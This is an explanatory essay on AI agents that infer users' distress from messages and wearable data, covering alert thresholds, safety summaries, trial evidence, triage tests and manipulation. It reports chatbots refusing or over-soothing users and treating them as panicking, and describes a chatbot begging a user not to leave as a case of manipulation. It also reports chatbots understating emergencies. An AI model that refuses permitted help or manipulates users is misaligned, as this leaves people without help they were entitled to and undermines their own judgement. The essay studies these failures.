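Ana's agent spoke because its estimate of 0.7 was above its threshold of 0.6. A simple calculation shows what a threshold like that assumes.

Let p be the probability that the person is distressed. Let B be the benefit of acting when the person is distressed, compared with doing nothing, and let C be the cost of acting when the person is not. On average, acting brings a benefit of pB and a cost of (1 − p)C. The agent should act when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, so the agent should act when

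p > C/(B + C).

B already counts the harm of a missed case, since it measures how much worse things go for a distressed person if the agent stays silent. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of C to B. A threshold of 0.6 is right if a wrong message does one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. That seems far too high for asking Ana how she is, but it may be too low for suggesting that she skip physiotherapy, which could slow her recovery.

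The agent therefore needs a separate threshold for each action. The ratios below are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Action | Assumed good and harm | Threshold | Who bears the cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how the morning is going | A right question does 10 times as much good as a wrong one does harm | 9% | The user, who is briefly annoyed |
| Send a note to the nurse | A right note does 4 times as much good as a wrong one does harm | 20% | The user, who loses some privacy, and patients who wait longer for the nurse |
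| Suggest postponing physiotherapy | Good and harm are equal | 50% | The user, who may recover more slowly |
| Call the police | A wrong call does 3 times as much harm as a right one does good | 75% | The user, anyone else at home and the officers |

For a more drastic action, B should count only the good it does beyond what the next mildest action would do. If a suicidal user would have accepted a helpline number, a police visit adds little benefit, so the threshold for sending police rises.

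With these ratios, the first detector's 12% precision in the million-user example is above the 9% threshold for a gentle question, but too low to justify a note to a nurse. Even a detector with 57% precision would not justify calling the police on a flag alone. These precisions are averages, though, and some flagged users will have written things that make their own probability far higher.

Some actions do so little harm when they are unneeded that the threshold for taking them can be very low. OpenAI (2025) described a router that sends the parts of a conversation showing signs of acute distress to a different model. If it is a false alarm, the user gets an answer from another model and may not notice.

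### Who pays for mistakes

A missed case does the most harm to the person at risk, and then to the family. A company that missed a suicidal user may also face a lawsuit and bad publicity, whereas one needless "Are you all right?" does it almost no harm. It therefore has a reason to set the threshold for gentle messages lower than its users would like. When an alert takes up staff time or risks angering customers, the company may instead have a reason to set the threshold higher. The same product can also produce both false alarms and missed cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers triggered no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts on accounts linked to a parent's.

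ChatGPT's recent history shows that even mild false alarms can drive users away. 9to5Mac reported that the GPT-5.2 Instant model sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions" and used phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." According to Entrepreneur, Reddit users who had only wanted information felt "infantilized" when the chatbot treated them as panicking, and some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presented the next model as a response to user feedback. The complaints don't show how common the irritation was or how many people the phrases helped. They do suggest that misplaced comfort can do some harm, and that the company felt the effects only because annoyed customers could leave, whereas a patient whose hospital supplies the app may have no alternative.

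Experts also disagree about what counts as a good response. In OpenAI's evaluation of replies to users in distress, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Any values a developer chooses for B and C will be contestable, and it would help if companies published them. A hospital could then argue that its patients need a different threshold from the general public.

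The rule also depends on p being accurate, but a score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance of distress. Wang and colleagues prompted PULSE's language model for a confidence score between 0 and 1, but defined only the ends of the scale, not values such as 0.7. Developers can correct the scores by comparing them with what people later report. This is slow and difficult for suicidal crises, because true cases are few and nobody can be sure what would have happened without the agent's response.

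### Evidence from earlier conversations

An agent that can't tell much from one message can look at earlier ones. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is routine from someone eight days out of surgery, but it may be a sign of suicide risk if the same person wrote the night before that there was no point in going on.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of risk. The system keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, currently suicide, self-harm or harm to others. If a later conversation raises such a concern, ChatGPT can take the notes into account and calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer.

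Taking an earlier remark into account could make a detector's flag much more informative. Suppose the remark is 50 times as common among people at risk as among everyone else. It raises the odds that a person is at risk from 1 to 666 to 50 to 666, a probability of about 7%. A flag from the first detector then raises the probability to 87%, compared with 12% without the earlier remark. This is the best case, because it assumes that the two signals are independent both among people at risk and among everyone else. The second signal adds very little if both have the same harmless cause, as they may when the person is a crime writer.

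OpenAI reports large gains for GPT-5.5 Instant in tests that imitated high-risk situations. When the warning signs were spread across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. When they were spread through one long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. But OpenAI doesn't give the rates of safe responses before or after. If the 39% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

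It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The nearest evidence is a test in ordinary chats, where users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. Most users have no worrying history, so the result is reassuring about them but is little evidence about people who were distressed one night and now ask a harmless question.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the lowest possible mark is 1, the accuracy average could reflect small errors in most notes or serious errors in about one in six. A wrong note may do more harm than a wrong reply because users can see and dispute a reply, but OpenAI's announcement describes no way for them to read or correct a note.

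An accurate note about a user's distress can mislead an agent once it is old. Suppose Ana types "I can't do this any more" on the worst night after her operation, and the agent records it. Two weeks later she is sleeping well and asks how many tablets she can safely take in a day. If the agent still treats the note as strong evidence of distress, it may answer a practical question with a helpline number. If she replies sharply, the agent could mistake her annoyance for distress. Deleting notes quickly reduces this danger, but a person can still be suicidal after the note is gone. A developer could instead give each sign less weight as it ages, though the right rate would differ between a passing remark and a detailed plan.

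According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, turning off memory and personalisation does not disable safety features that may use limited context from earlier conversations. The policy makes sense, because someone hiding a plan could otherwise switch the protection off, but a person who wants a fresh start may not get one.

PULSE offers some independent evidence that a record of the past improves predictions, though only slightly. Wang and colleagues had the system write a short lesson after each prediction and read the accumulated lessons before the next. Removing the lessons lowered balanced accuracy in predicting whether a person wanted to change how they felt by about 0.025, and had no consistent effect on the other predictions.

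### Whether well-timed prompts help

We have assumed so far that speaking to a distressed person does some good. If it does none, B is zero, the threshold rises to 1, and the agent should stay silent however sure it is that the person is in distress. The size of B has to be measured in trials.

von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025), in *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health and psychological well-being*, combined 23 studies of phone-based support with 2,563 participants. At the end of the programmes, people who received the support were better off than the comparison groups by 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26. An effect of that size means that a randomly chosen person with the support would do better than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.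 Symptoms of anxiety and depression improved slightly more (0.21), and well-being did not improve significantly (0.03).

The researchers rated their certainty in the overall result as low. In 19 of the 23 studies, they were concerned that participants had not followed the programme as intended, and three studies had high dropout. They also reported much larger effects one to six months later, averaging 0.65. Those figures compare participants with their own starting point, so they include any recovery that would have happened without the programme.

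Only 8 of the 23 programmes adapted to the person's state at that moment. The others used simpler triggers, and some sent support at fixed times. The meta-analysis therefore can't show that choosing the moment helps, only that small doses of support by phone probably help a little. To test the effect of timing, researchers need to give people the same support at different times.

In *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, Howe, Morshed and colleagues (2022) studied 86 participants over four weeks. Some scheduled their own stress-reduction exercises, and others got a prompt when the system detected stress. Those with stress-triggered prompts completed significantly more exercises, but their stress did not fall significantly more, either straight after an exercise or over the whole study. The sensors may have chosen the wrong moments, or the timing of an exercise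 may matter little. A trial of this size could also miss a small benefit. The number of completed exercises is a poor measure of whether such a system reduces stress. Participants liked the easy exercises best, although the demanding ones reduced stress the most.

A much smaller study suggests why detecting stress may not be enough. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers wore smartwatches for 22 days. When the watch detected a bodily reaction associated with stress, an app asked them what was happening, and they could then turn to a chatbot for help. They logged 98 events (43 negative, 30 neutral and 25 positive) and wanted help with 22 of them.

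Better stress detection would only partly have solved this. If the watch had flagged only the negative events, the two researchers would still have wanted help with just 20 of the 43. They didn't want it when rushing for a flight or feeling hungry, because the trouble was manageable, would soon pass or was something they preferred to handle alone. They wanted help with the same kind of problem, such as a fault in their code, on some days but not on others. The 98 events seem to exclude prompts that the researchers dismissed as no event, so they may have wanted help after fewer than one in five of all prompts.

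In a study by Neupane and colleagues, two researchers tested a system they had set up for themselves. One used the chatbot soon after each event and asked for help 16 times. The other logged about as many events but mostly waited until the end of the day, and asked for help 6 times. Neupane and colleagues take this as a sign that people are more likely to use help in the moment. It could equally mean that much of the stress went away without any help. With only two participants, the difference may also come down to personality.

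Adding body data hasn't clearly increased the benefit either. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that knew users' readings from a smart ring with one that remembered only past conversations. Sixty adults talked to one or the other every two days for four weeks. Reported stress fell by 14.2% with the ring data and 3.6% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the ring group started somewhat more stressed, so it had more room to improve. In several sessions, the chatbot with ring data brought up bodily signals although the person had reported little stress.

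The trials so far suggest that B is small in everyday stress, so thresholds should be fairly high even for mild messages. They provide very little evidence about suicidal crises, where the benefit of one right intervention could be enormous.

### Interruption and alert fatigue

Each message also affects how likely the user is to read later ones. People who get many alarms, most of them false or unimportant, tend to start ignoring all of them, which is called alert fatigue. The threshold rule doesn't account for this because it treats every decision separately. A needless message on Monday may do no immediate harm but make the user less likely to read an important one on Friday.

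The effect on staff can be worse, because their time is limited. In the earlier example of a hospital with 100 patients, 20 of them distressed, the app flagged 15 of the distressed patients and 8 others. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold to miss fewer people, and the app now flags 18 distressed patients and 32 others. The nurse gets 50 notes instead of 23. If the nurse still has time for only 23, and the notes all look alike, the nurse will reach about 8 distressed patients instead of 15.

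The same problem is larger for a chatbot with millions of users. If trained reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 11,335 flags in the first example, they would need almost 1,900 hours a week per million users. Only 225 of those hours would go to people who had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Ranking the flags by probability would help if the probabilities are reliable.

An agent can interrupt at a bad time even when it is right that someone is distressed. *Under Pressure* (2025), a study of workplace stress, found that stress goes on disabling people long after the event that caused it, and warns that it can make workers less responsive to help. A badly timed prompt may add to the stress. In their experiment on survey questions, Liu and colleagues adjusted the threshold for offering help to suit each person during the session, partly because help that comes too early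 interrupts someone who is still working the problem out. In PULSE's data, people said they were unavailable for support at 36% of the moments recorded.

Asking people how they feel before each message would avoid many false alarms, but the questions are interruptions too. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) used short surveys to decide when to encourage 25 people waiting for psychotherapy to turn to friends and family. Over 18 days, the participants completed 2,689 surveys and received 377 prompts, or about six surveys and less than one prompt per person per day.

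An easier remedy is to give users some control over timing. Participants in the trial by Howe and colleagues felt that stress-triggered prompts kept them accountable, but they also wanted a say in when the prompts came. For a patient like Ana, this could mean no messages before ten in the morning or during physiotherapy, except in emergencies.

Letting the agent learn from ignored messages is riskier. Someone who doesn't reply may be fine, busy, tired of being asked or too distressed to answer. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which people's moods predicted whether they would respond to the next prompt. An agent that treats every unanswered message as a false alarm could therefore raise its threshold for messaging someone who is getting worse.

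## What happens when a machine tells people how they feel

Telling someone that they seem anxious can make them anxious. When Ana's agent sent its message at 9:40, her pulse was 96 and the software could only guess why. If she reads the message, looks for signs of nerves and finds some, she may well be anxious by 9:45, and the guess will look correct.

### How a comment can change a feeling

The message suggests to Ana that she may be anxious, and people checking an idea about themselves tend to look for evidence that fits. She slept badly, her mouth is dry, and she hesitated on the stairs yesterday. All of that was true before the message came, but she hadn't taken it as evidence of anxiety. If the message had asked what was going well, she might have remembered walking to the kitchen without her stick.

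She may also reinterpret what her body is doing. A fast pulse feels much the same whether it comes from coffee, stairs or fear, so people rely partly on the situation to work out the cause. *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration* describes an experiment in which people judged the emotional intensity of faces while listening to tones that they believed were their own heartbeats. When people at rest heard tones at a heart rate normal for exercise, they rated neutral faces as more intense. During real exercise the tones made almost no difference, presumably because the listeners already had an explanation for a fast heartbeat. Ana is at rest at her kitchen table, and the only explanation she has is the one the agent just gave her.

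She may then defer to the agent because its claim seems to come from a measurement. Manufacturers have encouraged this. *Emotional Biosensing* (Howell, Chuang and colleagues, 2018) quotes an advertisement for a Microsoft wristband that promised the device "can know me better than I know myself". Many people also expect this kind of expertise from AI. *Applicable Scenarios, Desired Features, and Risks of AI Psychotherapists in Depression Treatment* (Xian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 452 people had written in 2023 about using AI to treat depression. Diagnosis was the most common use these people imagined, mentioned by 273 of them, and wrong diagnoses were among their main worries.

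If any of this makes Ana more anxious, her pulse may rise further, and the next reading will seem to confirm the message.

### False heartbeats

Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1960s by giving people false information about their own bodies. In 1966 Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of semi-nude women and played recorded sounds that most of them believed were their own heartbeats. The supposed heartbeat changed for some pictures, speeding up for some men and slowing down for others, and stayed the same for the other pictures. A comparison group heard the same sounds but did not believe they were heartbeats. The men rated the pictures that had apparently affected their hearts as more attractive, and follow-up work found that such preferences could last up to five weeks.

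Valins proposed that the men had looked for a reason their hearts had reacted and found it in the picture. Later experiments cast doubt on this. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988), in *False physiological feedback and emotion*, tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. They got the usual effect with only five seconds of feedback per picture, which earlier researchers had considered too short to search a picture for reasons. They then tried 17 variations, some with tourist views instead of people or eyeblinks instead of heartbeats, and the effect appeared under many conditions where the usual explanation did not seem to apply.

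Attention may explain part of it. In a 1981 experiment, 43 undergraduates looked at slides of skin diseases while hearing sounds that the researchers described as either heartbeats or electronic bleeps. The effect appeared only in students who attended to the sounds, and the description made no difference. If attention is enough, a message about anxiety could affect Ana even if she doesn't trust the watch.

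At least one attempt to extend the finding failed. Valins and a colleague had reported that people became less afraid of snakes after viewing slides of snakes while hearing a false heartbeat that suggested the viewers were calm. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* describes a partial replication that added an untreated group and a group led to believe that the snakes did affect them. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear. A false heartbeat may be able to change someone's opinion of a picture, which is easy to change, without changing a fear they have had for years.

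More recent studies have used false heartbeats to calm people. In 2016, Costa and colleagues tested EmotionCheck, a device that taps out a heartbeat on the wrist, on 67 university students who had to make a presentation. Students who felt a false, slow heartbeat reported less anxiety than a control group or students who felt their own real heartbeat. PsyPost reported a similar experiment with two groups of 25 people preparing a speech. Both groups believed the device on their wrist was monitoring their blood pressure. Anxiety and physical arousal rose less in the group that felt a slow, heartbeat-like vibration than in the group whose device was switched off. The researchers hadn't presented the vibration as a heart reading, so a slow rhythm may be soothing whatever people believe about it.

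*Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of this kind, including those of Valins and Costa, and found that most reported a significant effect on emotion. But it rated only four as good quality, and most of the participants were students. Only one study used spoken comments about a person's arousal, the closest match to Ana's message. The others used sounds, vibrations or displays. The research makes it quite likely that information about the body can shift a feeling, but it doesn't show how much a sentence from an agent would shift a patient's feelings, or for how long.

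### One signal with two descriptions

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, studied a situation closer to using an emotion-tracking product. They first surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many respondents expected such a system to measure their emotions objectively.

An experiment with 64 people measured skin conductance, which rises when the skin sweats slightly and indicates arousal, but not whether it is pleasant. Some participants were told that the readings showed how "alert and engaged" they were, others were told that they showed how "stressed" they were, and a control group got no description. The descriptions significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Participants reported ways of testing whether the system was right, but they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement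 because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

The developer's choice of label is therefore itself an intervention. Skin conductance data fits "alert" as well as "stressed", and judging by this experiment, the choice between them partly determines how the user ends up feeling.

The effect also makes an agent's accuracy harder to measure. The earlier hospital app sent messages to 15 distressed patients and 8 who were not distressed. Suppose the developer asks all 23 whether the message was right, and half of the 8 have come to believe they are anxious. The developer will count 19 correct messages out of 23, a precision of 83%, when the true figure is 65%. Software trained on those answers will assign higher confidence to its mistakes. To get the true figure, the developer would have to ask patients how they feel before showing them the label.

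### Four weeks with a ring

Shimgekar and colleagues tested MEM-STRESS, a smart-ring chatbot, with 60 adults from a university community. The study shows what happens when a chatbot repeatedly comments on the wearer's physical state. Before each conversation, the software compared the previous day's sleep, heart rate, activity and other readings with the wearer's average. It described any difference of 5% or more in a plain sentence, and a language model then wrote a cautious interpretation for the chatbot to use.

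| | Chatbot with ring data | Chatbot without |
|---|---|---|
| Average stress at the start (0–40) | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| Average stress after 12 sessions | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Praised tailored responses | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Agreed that the chatbot understood their situation | 62.1% | 39.3% |
| Said they now reflected differently on stress | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Found the suggestions generic or repetitive | 63.0% | 57.1% |

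Of these group comparisons, only the one for tailored responses was statistically significant. Stress fell by an estimated 2.3 points more with the ring data, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less, which is compatible with a useful benefit or none. People had also partly chosen their group by answering different flyers.

The conversations changed more clearly. The chatbot brought up activity in 71.8% of sessions with the ring group and sleep in 68.0%. Ring wearers used somewhat more words about the body and health than the others did (1.76% of their words against 1.45%), though some of the difference may come from repeating the chatbot's words. Some found the comments illuminating, and one said that the chatbot had helped them understand why they were stressed and that the stress "showed in my physical metrics". This could be real insight, or the chatbot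 may have persuaded them to read ordinary variation as stress, and the study gives no way to tell which. The ring group also wrote less about their own experiences, and Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the data may have replaced some of their own reflection.

The software also made mistakes that users could recognise. In the final questionnaire, 48.1% of the ring wearers reported sensor or tracking problems, such as a run logged as a swim. One participant complained that the chatbot sometimes described their sleep as bad when they had slept well and the ring had given the night a high score. In that case the sensor had worked, and the error arose when the software turned the reading into a comment. Comparing each night with an average could produce such errors, because a good night after several excellent ones will look like a decline.

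Another participant blamed themselves for a few unproductive days. The chatbot noted signs of stress and poor recovery in the ring data and replied that it made sense for their mindset to feel "more fragile right now". The participant explained that they had been travelling with their partner, which also fitted the rise in activity the ring had recorded.

Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that designers should make bodily data "a question, not a verdict", because a question leaves the user room to correct it. Ana's agent could have written, "Your pulse is higher than usual this morning. Do you know why?" The advice is sensible, but it comes from cases like these, not from a comparison of questions with statements. Asking Ana "Are you anxious?" could still suggest to her that she is, because it directs her attention to the same dry mouth and bad night as a statement would.

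### Comments that nobody asked for

People using a general chatbot haven't put on a sensor or signed up for comments on their state of mind. The users who complained about GPT-5.2 Instant were mostly annoyed, but a comment can do more harm when it draws on a person's psychiatric history.

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 283 people who had lived with mental health problems and had been harmed by a chatbot conversation. When one participant mentioned hearing noises at home, the chatbot suggested that the noises could be related to the participant's past schizophrenia. The participant began to distrust their own senses, although a doctor had described the condition as mild.

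The chatbot's suggestion was plausible because hearing things is a common symptom of schizophrenia. But people with schizophrenia also hear real noises from boilers, neighbours and mice. The diagnosis made one explanation more likely without ruling out the others, and the chatbot had no way to listen. A comment like this is also unusually hard to dismiss. Ana can take her own pulse, but someone who has just been told that their hearing may be unreliable can't check by listening harder.

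One case doesn't show how often this happens, and neither does the survey, because Chandra and colleagues recruited only people who had had a bad experience. About 70% of the incidents involved ChatGPT, in versions from 2024 or earlier. The harm lasted a few weeks in 27.6% of the incidents and up to a year or more in 7.6%.

A person who often hears that their moods are symptoms might also come to see themselves mainly as a patient. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found this concern in only one of the 32 conceptual articles it reviewed, so it is still a hypothesis. It is most plausible for people like Ana, who already have an illness or an operation that an agent can tie its remarks to.

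Failing to respond to distress can also do harm. Survey participants also often complained that chatbots had failed to notice or respond to their feelings. One asked how to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot's poorly explained refusal made the anxiety worse. Chandra and colleagues later held workshops with seven people who had lived with mental health problems and spoke for others who had. They wanted a chatbot to respond with empathy once it was clear that someone was struggling, but without assuming what the person wanted. One suggested that it should ask questions before "jumping to a solution", as a clinician would. A gentler or plainer tone may satisfy users who dislike being soothed, but it wouldn't have helped the person hearing noises, because the problem was the content of the remark.

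### False reassurance

Attributing a symptom to emotion can also falsely reassure someone, even if the agent never says they are well. After a hip replacement, a fast pulse and shortness of breath can be signs of anxiety or of a blood clot in the lung, which can kill. If Ana's agent attributes her pulse to anxiety and offers a breathing exercise, she may spend an hour on the exercise when she should be calling an ambulance.

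Researchers have given chatbots written patient cases, called vignettes, to test how well the chatbots judge urgency. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance, including how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether relatives or friends had played the symptoms down.

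In 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department at once. In one asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but gave the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason for less concern. It missed no emergencies in 128 responses about textbook cases such as stroke, and the failures came with conditions that start mildly and get worse.

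The 52% comes from only four vignettes describing two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, also objected to the test's format, which made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. They gave the basic versions of the same four vignettes to six other models. With the original prompt, 17% of the responses were not urgent enough. When the models could answer in their own words, the figure rose to 50%, but every one of those answers told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no category for same-day care, so the graders counted it as 24 to 48 hours.

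Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that a headline rate like ChatGPT Health's 52% can depend heavily on how the answers are scored. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that the format produced its 52%. The difference between "today" and "within two days" is large for a patient, but even "today" could be too late for someone whose lungs are failing.

Newer models seem to do better, though they still make mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

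Most worryingly, ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing its banner with a link to a US crisis line in cases about suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a case about a 27-year-old who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks and had thought of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only the patient's account. It appeared in none when the researchers added normal results from routine blood tests, which can't show whether someone will take an overdose. Across all 14 suicide vignettes, the banner appeared for only four. It was more reliable for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

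The banner is only one safeguard, and the replies still urged the 27-year-old to get professional help within a day or two. But any agent that combines what people say with physical measurements could discount a patient's own words because of a normal pulse, as happened here with the normal blood tests.

Chatbots answering questions about mental health more often overstate urgency than understate it. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots gave insufficiently urgent advice in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, with a wide uncertainty range (1.8% to 15.9%). Of all their errors, 97.1% overstated the urgency. They did worst on cases that called for an assessment within a week, judging about one in five correctly and mostly recommending faster care.

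In the emergencies they missed, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but advised waiting a day or two because there was no suicidal intent or violence. Someone too confused or depressed to eat may show neither. The test was also easier than real life, where a frightened person may type one line and leave out the most important fact. Each test message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words.

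### Nurses and relatives who see the score

A reading can mislead people other than the person being measured. If Ana's nurse sees "anxious, 0.7" on a dashboard, the nurse may visit or phone her already expecting anxiety, and may then take breathlessness as a sign of it. Ana's daughter, checking the same app from work, may see a calm score and decide not to phone.

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to an automated system's output. It leads to two kinds of error. People act on a wrong output, as when the nurse treats a clot as anxiety, or they fail to act because the system has raised no alarm, as when the daughter doesn't ring.

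The damage is clear in the earlier hospital example, where the app flags 15 of 20 distressed patients and 8 others. Suppose a nurse who talks to a patient is as accurate as the app and makes mistakes unrelated to the app's. If the nurse assesses everyone without seeing the app's scores, a patient flagged by both has a 93% chance of being distressed, compared with 65% for one flagged by the app alone. But if the nurse sees the score first and goes along with it, the chance stays at 65%, even though the hospital will believe it has a second opinion.

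The five distressed patients whom the app missed fare even worse. A nurse who assessed them independently would catch about four, but if nurses visit only flagged patients, they will miss all five. A busy ward that bought the app to save time has a strong incentive to work that way.

A nurse can't use the chatbots' confidence ratings to decide which answers to check. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate their own confidence, 95.6% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

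Relatives and software can also mislead each other. In borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health changed its advice 13.3% of the time when family or friends had played down the symptoms, and 3.3% of the time otherwise. Most changes were towards less urgent care, although nearly all the advice stayed within what doctors considered acceptable. So Ana's daughter, reassured by a score that indicated calm, might tell a chatbot that her mother is probably just nervous, and the chatbot's less urgent advice would then seem to confirm the score.

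These triage tests examined the software alone. Its errors were common enough to matter, but the tests didn't measure how often a nurse or relative would catch them.

### When deferring makes sense

Ignoring the software isn't always wise either, because human judgement can be worse. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two chatbots on about 1,500 children, using physicians' decisions as the standard. Nurses agreed with the physicians on 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o on 76.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. Nurses would therefore have matched the physicians more often by always deferring to ChatGPT, but less often by always deferring to Grok. Both chatbots can justify their answers fluently, so a nurse would need their track records, ideally with similar patients, to know which to trust. The physicians could also have been wrong, which would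 change all three scores.

People misjudge their own bodies as well. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1999), researchers gave 60 men fast, slow or no heartbeat feedback, then asked them to count their own heartbeats. Those given slow feedback counted less accurately than the others. So people's sense of their own pulse is unreliable enough that a good sensor can be useful and a bad one can mislead them.

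How far Ana should defer to the agent depends on what it claims. If it reports a pulse of 96, she should probably believe it, since a watch counts heartbeats better than she does when she is at rest. If it tells her that she slept for five hours, it may be right even if the night felt longer. Her own account is still better evidence of whether she feels anxious. Neither she nor the agent may be able to explain why her pulse is high. She knows about the coffee, the stairs and the pain, which the software may have no record of, but neither would detect a clot.

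How much to trust a system's answer also depends on which way it usually errs. The psychiatric chatbots erred mostly towards urgency, so their mild answers deserved more trust than their alarming ones. In all 23 emergencies they missed, they still advised seeking help within two days rather than recommending routine care. This is reassuring only if the user has told the chatbot everything relevant, as the test messages did. ChatGPT Health's mild answers about asthma deserved much less trust.

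Illness can make a person's own account less reliable just when they most need it. Someone who is delirious after surgery or having a psychotic episode may be wrong about what they see, hear and feel. Even then, the best alternative is often another person rather than a sensor. The participant who heard noises at home, for example, could have asked a neighbour to come round and listen.

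## When a suggestion becomes manipulation or undue influence

If Ana postpones her physiotherapy because the agent suggested it, the agent has influenced her. That isn't wrong in itself, since a leaflet or a worried daughter could have had the same effect. Whether the suggestion wronged her depends on how it influenced her and whose purposes it served, and she can't tell either from a message that reads "You seem anxious today."

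### From informing to coercing

| Kind of influence | How it works | What Ana's agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Adds facts and leaves the choice alone | Report a pulse of 96 against her usual 78 |
| Persuading | Gives reasons she can examine | Argue that one day's rest after a bad night does little harm |
| Nudging | Rearranges the options without removing any | Make "Postpone" the large green button |
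| Manipulating | Bypasses or exploits her judgement | Wait until she is most frightened, then exaggerate the risk of going |
| Coercing | Leaves her no acceptable alternative | Threaten to report her as uncooperative unless she postpones |

This section takes its distinction between persuasion and manipulation from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. In rational persuasion, the goal is open and the attempt succeeds only if the reasons hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm even when it fails, and any bad decision it causes as a further harm. The EU's AI Act, by contrast,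 bans manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. Unlike someone facing a threat, a manipulated person doesn't see the influence and so can't resent or resist it. On this account, an agent that uses a pulse reading to time a suggestion without telling the user is already suspect.

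But a guilt trip can work openly. Most people would call a chatbot manipulative if it begged its user not to leave, even though it would be hiding very little. Robert Noggle's account handles that case better. He holds that manipulators try to put people into a faulty mental state, such as guilt over a wrong they haven't done or fear out of proportion to the danger. But somebody has to decide how much fear a danger deserves, and that is far from obvious eight days after a hip replacement.

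Nudges are borderline cases. The green button is harmless if Ana would still press it after someone explained how the design steers her. If it works only because she is too tired to read the small grey alternative, it is hard to distinguish from manipulation.

### Undue influence

Undue influence is a separate legal idea that concerns the relationship between two people more than any trick, and it doesn't require anyone to have lied. In English law, a court may presume it when someone trusts another person and then agrees to something that calls for an explanation, such as giving away a house. The stronger party then has to show that the decision was free, often by pointing to independent advice. Courts have long treated doctor and patient as having this kind of relationship of trust.

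The idea also applies to consent to treatment. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman injured in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that the refusal did not bind her doctors, partly because her mother's influence had overridden her will. Lord Donaldson accepted that even strong persuasion is legitimate if the decision remains the patient's own. But he noted that patients who are tired, in pain or depressed are less able to resist, and that it matters who is persuading them.

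Research ethics has a similar rule. The Belmont Report, which a US commission published in 1979, warned that an inducement most people could freely accept or refuse may become undue influence on someone who is especially vulnerable.

So the same sentence could be ordinary advice to a rested person but undue pressure on Ana. She has slept for five hours, she is in pain, and the agent comes from the hospital that operated on her.

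### Changing one fact at a time

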